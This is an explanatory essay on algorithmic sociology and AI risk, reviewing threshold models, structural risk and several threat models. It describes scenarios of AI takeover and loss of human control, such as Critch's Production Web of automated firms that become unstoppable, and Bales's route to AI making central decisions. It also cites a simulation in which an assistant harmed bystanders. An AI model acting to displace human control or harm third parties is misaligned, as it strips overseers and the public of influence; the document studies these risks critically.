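# Algorithmic Sociology and AI Risk Assessment

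## What algorithmic sociology is

Algorithmic sociology is the study of social systems in which algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) take part alongside people. "Algorithm" here means any automated procedure that sorts, ranks, prices, recommends or replies, including news feeds, credit scores, share-trading programs and chatbots. The field is mainly about collective effects, also called emergent effects, which are outcomes of a whole group or society that can't be inferred by looking at its members one at a time. A traffic jam is an everyday example, because the drivers bring each other to a standstill even though every one of them wants to move.

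The term "algorithmic sociology" is rare and has no settled meaning. Most of the relevant research goes by other names, such as machine behaviour, human-machine social systems or the sociology of AI, and no established school of algorithmic sociology works on catastrophic risk. In *A Sociological Eye on AI*, Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) reviewed what social scientists had written about generative AI since 2024. They found a large, fragmented literature with no agreed framework, whose strands often developed in parallel with little exchange. The term therefore describes an approach, and anyone who uses it has to draw evidence from several fields.

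### Three meanings of the label

Sociology done *with* algorithms uses machine learning, simulations and the digital traces that people leave behind to study ordinary human society. Keuschnigg, Lovsjö and Hedström (2017), in *Analytical sociology and computational social science*, describe a good example from Denmark. Researchers gave students mobile phones that logged their contacts, then ran virtual epidemics on the data, "infecting" some students and "vaccinating" others. Vaccinating the students who were most central in the online network contained the outbreak considerably better than standard strategies did. The computer is an instrument in such work, as a telescope is in astronomy, and the society under study would be much the same without it. (Whether society has laws for such instruments to find is an old dispute about "social physics", which Marres (2026), in *Social Physics, or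 the Interpretative Turn?*, reopens for the age of AI.)

The sociology *of* algorithms studies algorithms as part of society, as a sociologist might study schools or banks. Researchers ask who builds a system, whom it sorts, and how people change their behavior once it is in place.

The phrase can also mean the study of groups whose members are themselves algorithms. This became practical with language models, which learn from text and produce text in reply, and with AI agents, which take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, distinguishes this study of what agents produce among themselves from research on what AI does to people and research on mixed human-machine systems. Other names for it include "silicon sociology", which *Form Without Function* (2026) traces to Lin and colleagues, and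 "sociology of machines", which *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) calls for. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats such societies as a distinct object of science.

The sociology of algorithms matters most for risk assessment, followed by the study of groups of agents. Doing sociology with algorithms supplies methods, but a better epidemic simulation is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Groups of agents matter because they already work among people, including in high-stakes fields, as *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* points out. A strange convention among a thousand agents in a sealed laboratory would not affect anyone outside, but the same convention among agents that approve loans or manage servers could. These categories overlap in practice, since a simulated society of language models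 is both an instrument for studying people and a group of machines.

### How the approach developed

Steve Woolgar raised the question early, in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985). Much of the AI of that time consisted of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Woolgar found that discussions of these programs relied on a few stock contrasts between human behaviour and machine intelligence. One option, Woolgar suggested, was to use AI to re-examine sociology's founding assumption that there is something distinctively "social" about what humans do.

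By 2019, AI systems had become common enough to need study in their own right. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and that builders tend to check whether a system does its intended job, such as keeping a car on the road or winning a game. They proposed studying AI as biologists study animals, by observing it in its surroundings, and adopted four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what triggers a behaviour, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves, and how it evolved.

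The question of function leads to sociology. A website that does not maximise the time people spend on it may lose out to one that does, so competition favours algorithms that maximise that time, whatever any single company would prefer. Software also evolves differently from living things, since one change to a driverless car can reach millions of cars in a single update. Rahwan and colleagues sorted the research by scale into single machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems of machines and people. They rated the hybrids among the most important and the hardest to study.

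Sociologists approached the same subject by studying power. Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade's "The Society of Algorithms" (2021) reviewed research on who controls code and data, and on how automated scoring affects people's chances in credit, schooling and the courts.

Airoldi (2022) later proposed a theory in *Machine Habitus*. "Habitus" is the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's word for the habits, tastes and expectations that people pick up from their upbringing and social position and act on without thinking. Airoldi holds that machine learning systems acquire something comparable, "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" (quoted in Rödl's 2022 review of the book). Designers first set up a system for a purpose. It then trains on a large, general body of data, roughly as a child learns at home, and finally adapts to particular users, as an adult learns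 the ways of a new workplace.

Society shapes the code through training data, which record what people have already said and chosen, and the code then shapes society because people choose from what it shows them. For example, if a music service's recommender has learned that fans of one style rarely play another, it stops offering them the other style. They then hear even less of it, and the next round of data confirms the divide. The recommender does not need to understand music to have this effect, and Airoldi grants that such machines have no consciousness or real understanding.

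A system can also nudge people away from their habits, so the circle does not have to preserve old divisions. This can happen user by user or, if the platform changes what the whole system optimizes for, everywhere at once. The last case matters for risk assessment because one company's decision can alter what millions of people see. But as Rödl notes, the book's examples come more and more from taste and everyday consumption, and readers have to apply the ideas to other fields themselves. The book offers a vocabulary and does not measure how large any of these effects are.

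Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the approach in *Human-machine social systems*. They call for "a new sociology of humans and machines", a phrase that became the title of the journal version. They treat people and machines as members of one social system, and stress that it contains many machines, of different makes, which act on people and on each other. They sort the evidence into five types of situation.

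| Situation | What the participants face | What happened when machines joined in |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A goal they cannot share, as in auctions and markets | Trading algorithms made prices more accurate but also produced spikes and crashes; pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high |
| Coordination | A choice that pays only if it fits the choices of others, such as which side of the road to drive on | Bots that acted slightly at random helped groups out of deadlock; bots that had learned to imitate people adapted slowly and held groups back |
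| Cooperation | A choice that costs the individual and benefits the group | A few disguised bots that always cooperated raised cooperation in some networks and failed to in others |
| Contagion | Opinions, moods and habits that pass from person to person | Social media bots with little influence on any one person still spread misinformation and sharpened conflict |
| Collective decision-making | Many separate judgements that have to become one | Algorithms brought in unfamiliar solutions and improved accuracy, while some human volunteers drifted away |

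Adding machines to a group changes what it does, partly because machines behave differently from people. They are faster, more persistent and harder to influence, so bots will change a group's results even if no human notices them. People also treat machines differently, cooperating less with a partner they know is a bot and judging its mistakes more harshly. Finally, machines change how people deal with each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that in markets with algorithmic traders, the human traders also act more rationally and price bubbles shrink.

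Their cases also suggest that how alike the machines are matters a great deal. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, mostly react in the same way to the same public information. This comes close to what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms and their errors coincide. The programs' shared reactions usually steady prices, but in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, they amplified a fall they had not started. On Wikipedia, by contrast, when the anti-vandalism program ClueBot NG went down for a time, a varied mix of other bots, software-assisted editors and ordinary volunteers still removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual.

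Tsvetkova and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a way of thinking and did not search the literature systematically. They also left out recommender systems, the algorithms that select what people see in a feed. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to know how machines affect society.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the classic demonstration that a group's behaviour can differ from what its members want. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she joins in. The threshold sums up the costs and benefits of joining. A bigger riot means a smaller chance of arrest, and people differ in how much safety they need and in what they would get out of rioting.

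Suppose a crowd of 100 has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else in the square will follow a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small to detect with an opinion survey.

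Granovetter gives the general rule as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd that is rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. In words, the rioters at the next moment are all those for whom the present number of rioters is enough. The process comes to rest where F(r) = r, which in the original crowd means 100 people and in the altered crowd means one.

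Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first event as "A crowd of radicals engaged in riotous behavior" and the second as the work of one deranged troublemaker among solid citizens. Both reports would be wrong about the people, which is why he warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Conversely, a complete list of everyone's preferences is not enough to predict the outcome without an account of how those preferences combine. The same reasoning also applies to strikes, rumours, voting, migration, the adoption of new technologies and walking out of a boring lecture.

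Granovetter's example is arithmetic about an invented crowd, and he did not test it on real ones. Real people are also less exact about their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each simulated person act with a probability that rises as the crowd approaches his or her threshold. Their formula gives somebody with threshold 2 about a 45 percent chance of joining a lone rioter at the lower of their two main noise levels, so the gap that stopped the altered crowd is no longer much of an obstacle. They found that a little randomness in individuals made the collective result *more* predictable. The extreme fragility of the original example is thus partly a product of its assumption that thresholds are exact. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter's central claim that a cascade can stall at a level that does not reflect what the members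 want.

Macy and Evtushenko also describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1, so they are all eager to act but wait for someone else to throw the first rock. If one automated account that acts regardless of the others joins the group, everybody acts under the original rule. An examiner who tested that account by itself would see it do one small thing, but would not see its effect on the group.

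### Mechanisms, loops and forecasts that change their object

The threshold cascade is a social mechanism, a recurring causal process by which people's actions and interactions produce a social outcome. Keuschnigg and colleagues belong to analytical sociology, a school whose members want every explanation to name such a process, not just a correlation. One of their examples is a study of an American high school by Peter Bearman and co-workers, who mapped the pupils' romantic relationships and found long branching chains with hardly any closed loops. The researchers simulated several mechanisms that might have produced this shape, and a norm against dating the ex of your ex's new partner fitted best. The norm could shape the network without pupils knowing anything about the network.

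Mechanisms matter for policy as well as for explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues observe that intervening in a market requires knowing how it works, even though it may be possible to predict share prices from the mood of Twitter posts.

Many mechanisms are feedback loops, in which an effect acts back on its cause. Positive feedback strengthens the cause and negative feedback weakens it; the terms don't mean good and bad. In a bank run, withdrawals frighten other customers into withdrawing, and this positive feedback ruins the bank. A possible case of negative feedback comes from Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify scientific images. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, volunteers and machine classifiers together found candidate supernovae (exploding stars) more effectively than either did alone, but the combination also made volunteers less likely to stay, and with fewer volunteers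 the AI's performance could fall.

In a bank run, the belief that the bank will fail may be false at first and become true because customers act on it, a point that Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes from the sociologist Robert Merton. Performativity is the wider term for how a description, model or forecast can change the thing it describes. Economic models and indices can do this when people begin to behave as the model assumes. Jedlička argues that people will likewise respond to what they take AI to be as well as to what it objectively does. Warnings of catastrophe are therefore hard to evaluate. If governments act on a warning because they believe it, their action may make the warning false, and a simple tally of forecasts would count it as a mistake.

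### One system, or people and systems together

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Analysts often study such risks through a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen. In the conventional accounts, as Jedlička summarises them, AI systems rapidly seize control. The focus is then on one AI system, or one developer's systems, and the natural questions are technical ones, such as what the system can do, what it aims at, and whether it will accept correction. Developers can investigate these questions before release by testing the system by itself, which is called model-level evaluation.

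Algorithmic sociology studies a larger unit, made up of people, institutions and AI systems together. Its counterpart in testing is system-level evaluation, which examines what happens when many people and many systems interact. For example, suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly rejects one good applicant in 20. If three lenders use different models with that error rate and the errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject about one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same model, the figure is one in 20, although testing each lender's model separately would show the same error rate in both cases.

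An inspector who checks events one by one will similarly miss harms that build up through repetition. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how such harms may grow through repeated use and feedback without any single event that clearly breaks a requirement. Some writers extend this reasoning to existential risk, in scenarios of gradual disempowerment where humans lose influence as AI replaces them.

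Testing individual AI systems is still worthwhile, because developers can do it before release, which is impossible with a whole society, and because a model that could help design a pathogen would be dangerous under almost any institutions. Tsvetkova and colleagues urge policymakers to approach AI "not as a single existential threat" but as a multiplicity of machines. Their evidence supports considering many machines together, since even simple programs have made a market crash worse when there were enough of them. It does not rule out an existential threat from one very capable system, because few of the machines in their review used sophisticated AI.

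A flash crash is also a long way from human extinction, and a threat model has to cover each step between them. Sociologists have been slow to attempt this. *A sociology without humans*, on AI as a threat to humanity and sociology's response to it, appeared in *Current Sociology* only in March 2026. A sociological threat model would need to include who adopts the system first, how many others must have adopted it before the rest feel they have to, and who can still refuse, all of which a purely technical model can leave out.

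## How harm could build up through social systems

Several writers have built threat models in which AI leads to catastrophe through social systems. None requires a single AI system that turns against its developers, though some allow for one. These models are arguments about the future, not findings, so their value depends on whether each step is plausible and whether observations could disprove it.

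### Structural risk

In 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories tend to cover only the last step before the harm. They gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Nobody had misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

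Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their alternative a structural perspective. They used "structure" to mean the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, which AI can change. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. It would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, possibly leading to a war in which no AI was used.

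Structure also affects how people build AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

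The argument can be put like this:

1. People and organisations respond to the incentives of their situation, including pressure from rivals.
2. AI changes those incentives, and the incentives influence how people build and use AI.
3. Some of the resulting situations push even competent, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices.
4. In those situations, changing the behaviour of any one person or organisation leaves the danger about as large as before.
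5. Some of the risk from AI will therefore remain even if nobody misuses it and every system works as designed.

The claim that changing one decision-maker makes little difference is the hardest to defend, and the Uber case partly counts against it. If one manager had insisted on leaving the automatic braking on, the victim would probably have lived. A defender could reply that a rival under the same pressure would then have killed somebody else, but showing this would take evidence from several companies, not just one crash. The claim is weaker wherever one firm or government becomes more cautious and the total danger falls, even though its rivals' incentives stay the same.

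It also doesn't justify fatalism, because people can change structures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where states acted together to hold off a technology's destabilising effects.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later divided structural risks into three groups. Some begin with social conditions, such as a race between companies that leads one of them to release an untested model. Others begin with an AI system, such as a feed algorithm that alters how people vote. The rest are harmful feedback loops between social conditions and AI systems, which Kilian singles out because they can drive escalation. Kilian's historical example is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all sides considered unthinkable before the First World War but took up once Germany had used it.

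Kilian admits that sorting risks by cause is a chicken-and-egg problem, since each kind of cause sets off the others. Some researchers also hold that most AI risks are structural, and if they are right, calling a risk structural tells us little about it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likewise warns that a category defined by how important the structural causes are would have vague boundaries. The structural perspective therefore works better as a question to ask about any threat model than as a separate kind of catastrophe. Its premises also do not imply anything about how large the harm will be.

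*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) offers one way to connect harm that builds up through social systems to existential risk. The paper follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining a risk factor as a situation that may not be an existential risk in itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them toward using or developing weapons of mass destruction.

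Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use could contribute to such harm by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by damaging the supply of reliable information. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that struggles to regulate such companies may also struggle to make them act in an emergency. Rivalry over AI could also make it harder for states to cooperate on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

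This is the most modest claim in the literature. It assumes no future breakthrough, only that other dangers exist and that AI makes them somewhat worse. However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out most of AI's benefits and did not try to estimate the net effect. For example, AI could weaken cooperation but still reduce the overall risk from pandemics if it improved defences against them enough.

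### Production without anyone in charge

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) extends the structural idea to human extinction. "Multipolar" means involving many powerful actors rather than one. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group will also still arrive if the people at the front change places with the people at the back.

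Critch's main story, the "Production Web", starts with software that helps managers to run companies and ends with the death of the last humans. Its steps are these:

1. Companies that let AI make more of their decisions work faster and more cheaply than companies that keep people in charge.
2. Competition converts or eliminates the companies that hold back, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.
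3. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can produce everything they need without outside help.
4. By the time people agree that these companies are harming them, the companies are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them.
5. Production goes on and uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

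Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers automate their jobs first in one version and engineers do in another, while in a third the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Everyone dies in all of them, because whenever some part of the economy stays slow and human, competitors can make money by replacing it.

In a shorter story, two countries each threaten all-out retaliation if their detection systems report an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether machines launch the weapons or human officers do so on standing orders.

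If the process is this robust, making each AI system safe will not be enough, and neither will shutting down the worst company. Critch wants developers to build systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and wants governments and industries to reduce the competitive pressure. Some robust processes are beneficial, and Critch endorses a proposal for private regulators to compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

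The story is least convincing when the companies become impossible to stop. For most of the story, they still have owners, buildings, licences and suppliers that the law can reach. Critch explains that governments are slow to act because goods are cheap, nobody can prove harm to consumers, and stricter countries fall behind. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that every major government would lose the ability to act before its citizens were in mortal danger.

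The claims about competition are easier to test. They would look doubtful if fully automated firms did no better than firms that kept people in important positions, or if countries with strict rules kept their industries. Critch cites policy research that found competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That figure is a personal judgement and can't be calculated, because no one has measured how likely each step towards that outcome is.

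### Many harms and one trigger

In Critch's account one pressure does most of the work. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a catastrophe that has many causes. Kasirzadeh begins by separating two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, typically when a superintelligent AI takes over. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event brings about a collapse from which it cannot recover. This second kind is accumulative risk, and the case for it has five steps:

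1. AI causes many harms that are serious where they occur but do not threaten humanity.
2. The harms affect systems that depend on each other, so they compound.
3. Compounded harm erodes resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb a shock and recover from it.
4. Once resilience has fallen far enough, a shock that society would earlier have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.
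5. The collapse is permanent.

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2035 scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes are almost impossible to tell from real recordings, and propagandists tailor them to individuals. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Some private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. AI-designed financial products have hidden risks, and trading programs amplify every market swing.

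Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, which leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people unable to agree on what is happening or whom to believe, so attempts to restore order fail. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

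The scenario illustrates the hypothesis less well than it seems to. If the hypothesis is right, a modest disturbance should be enough once society is fragile. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is enormous, and many people would call it decisive on its own. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the collapse is due to ten years of erosion and how much to the attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further and faster. The step from global to permanent collapse has the least support, because tighter connection is not a reason to expect a collapse to last for ever, and humanity survived Covid-19.

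The claim about resilience is the easiest to check by observation. Researchers could compare how quickly places with heavy and light AI use recover from power cuts, cyberattacks and market shocks. If the heavy users recover just as fast, the harms are not accumulating in the way the argument requires. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies, and proposes simulations to refine the hypothesis.

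### Polycrisis

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a closely related argument in a form that is easier to inspect. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, divides the threat model into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. The harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the same harms would do separately.
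3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The claim about interaction is that two harms occurring together cause much more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone.

Bales mainly argues that some harms aggravate all the others by reducing society's general ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality can produce unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so they have less reason to use their influence against those harms. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree that a problem exists.

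Bales explicitly assumes that in the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual takeover story at the start, but a takeover could still happen later, because a society in polycrisis may hand much of its power to AI systems and be unable to resist them. Takeover is one of three routes Bales describes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe. The others are an extreme and lasting concentration of power in a few hands, and a loss of control in which AI systems make the central decisions and nobody can change course.

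Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. The paper largely meets that standard. The claim about interaction is the hardest to use in estimating a probability, because harms can also offset each other. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation and so prevents other harms. But Bales focuses on the bad interactions, because the paper is about what happens when things go badly wrong, and leaves open whether the good or the bad ones would dominate in practice. If institutions got better at handling AI-related emergencies as more of them occurred, that would be evidence against the model.

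### Gradual disempowerment

The accounts of Kasirzadeh and Bales involve visible damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that could happen in a prosperous and orderly society. They start from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions have never been able to run without human work and thought, and this is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the alternative. The argument, slightly rearranged, is this:

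1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they need people.
3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition rewards whoever makes the substitution.
4. As the need for people falls, both their deliberate control and their built-in importance weaken, and institutions drift away from what people want.
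5. A loss of influence in one institution makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and cannot reverse this.

**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to workers for over a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into more complicated ones. If AI can do those too, wages shrink, and people lose some of the purchasing power that gives companies a reason to make what they want. The decline may start before AI can do a job, because workers have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over.

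Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread. Harmful ones often succeed, but there has always been a limit, since a belief that ruins its believers eventually has no one left to hold it. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read could remove that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even a model from another company could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

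Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of schooling and political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. The closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position, but unlike a rentier state, it would not need human police who could refuse its orders.

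Kulveit and colleagues argue that power passes between institutions whether or not it serves people, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. The state may therefore fail to restrain companies, and culture may fail to restrain the state. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for income, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

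A simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives limited support to the idea that AI can cause harm without being hostile. An AI assistant that helped one person reduced a bystander's power in 27 to 96 percent of the generated settings, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. More capable assistants did not always cause more harm. The result comes from simple simulated environments and may not apply to economies, but it shows that an assistant can serve its user well and still leave someone else worse off.

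Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties with each other than before, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

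The argument depends most heavily on the idea that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. But institutions also serve people for other reasons. Many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but do vote, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one since. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count only because human officials, judges and soldiers uphold the result, and that AI may replace those people too. The disagreement is then about whether rules made while people were needed would still hold once they were not. The rentier states do not settle this, because all of them still had human soldiers and officials.

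The theory is compatible with good economic news. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, and the economy can grow throughout while people lose relative power. This makes the theory hard to test with ordinary statistics, so they propose others: AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that humans create, and how well democratic procedures still influence policy. The theory would be in doubt if AI took over much of the work while labour's share of income held steady, or if governments that no longer depended on their citizens' taxes kept doing what voters asked.

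### Losing influence and losing it for good

The claim that people will never regain their influence is much stronger than the claim that their influence will decline. A country can lose its democracy and restore it a generation later. Only a permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe, and even good evidence that people are handing decisions to AI supports the claim of decline without showing that it will be permanent. The same distinction applies to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, distinguishes the disempowerment that can occur in particular conversations from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

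The harm might be permanent because people would lose the tools they use to correct their institutions. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a revolt has a chance because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If AI removes the need for workers and soldiers, neither threat remains. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about government, arguing that institutions cut out human deliberation when it looks like an expensive bottleneck, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody can contest their decisions.

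Kulveit and colleagues allow that every AI system may keep following its instructions. In that case, the people who instruct the systems could tell them to give influence back. The loss of influence is therefore permanent only if those people don't want to reverse it, can't do so without being overtaken by rivals, or no longer exist as a group with real authority. Kulveit and colleagues mainly cite rivalry, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. Permanence then depends on whether governments can cooperate, which they have sometimes done, as in the treaties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss.

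Nobody knows where the point of no return would be. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question and say that intervention is still possible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI.

The most useful evidence would be cases where companies and public agencies handed a function to AI and later gave it back to people. If such reversals were common and did not hurt the organizations, the shift to AI would look less likely to be permanent. Early reversals should count for only a little, because the theory is consistent with them while organizations still depend little on AI. A better test is whether reversals become rarer and more expensive as AI spreads. Reversals would also depend on how hard people fought for them.

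## Sociological objections to the gradual scenarios

The gradual scenarios describe societies that lose their influence or resilience over many years while their members do surprisingly little about it. In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this the centre of a critique of Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and the gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues.

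Jedlička objects that both accounts use only positive feedback, so each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts it. In Jedlička's view, they also treat the public as onlookers and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička traces these faults to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. A weaker version grants that society influences technology but treats technology as the main driver. Jedlička prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

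The charges are partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, though briefly, and expect, perhaps wrongly, that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Bales, whom Jedlička does not discuss, explicitly describes negative feedback, giving the example of an AI accident that leads to careful regulation. Still, people in these accounts rarely organise against AI with much effect, though history gives reason to expect that they would try.

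### What Jedlička adds

Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual scenario. The most basic is interpretation, the kind of self-fulfilling belief that drives a bank run. Karl Marx predicted that industrial capitalism would lead to conflict between workers and owners. Movements then formed to bring about that conflict, and others formed to stop them. A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to keep workers away from socialism. A widely believed forecast of gradual disempowerment could have either effect.

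Beliefs matter most when people organise around them, which usually provokes others to organise in response. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI might similarly produce opposing blocs of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, made AI an issue in their 2023 strike. But the historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and the British textile industry went on mechanising.

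Early decisions can also limit later ones (path dependence) until reversing them becomes too expensive (lock-in). British railway companies built tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard gauge with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Politics and war decided these outcomes at least as much as engineering did. Jedlička expects early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models and which political rules they train into them, to have similarly lasting effects.

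Jedlička presents lock-in as a reason to expect many possible futures. That holds before the early choices are made, but afterwards lock-in narrows the range of futures. It could therefore strengthen the least supported step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the claim that people could never regain their influence, because lock-in might prevent them from doing so.

Countries with different institutions may also adopt AI differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger worker protections, could absorb job losses more easily than the United States, and that China's Communist Party could control both the spread of AI and public debate about it. Jedlička gives no historical case, but nuclear power is a good one. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

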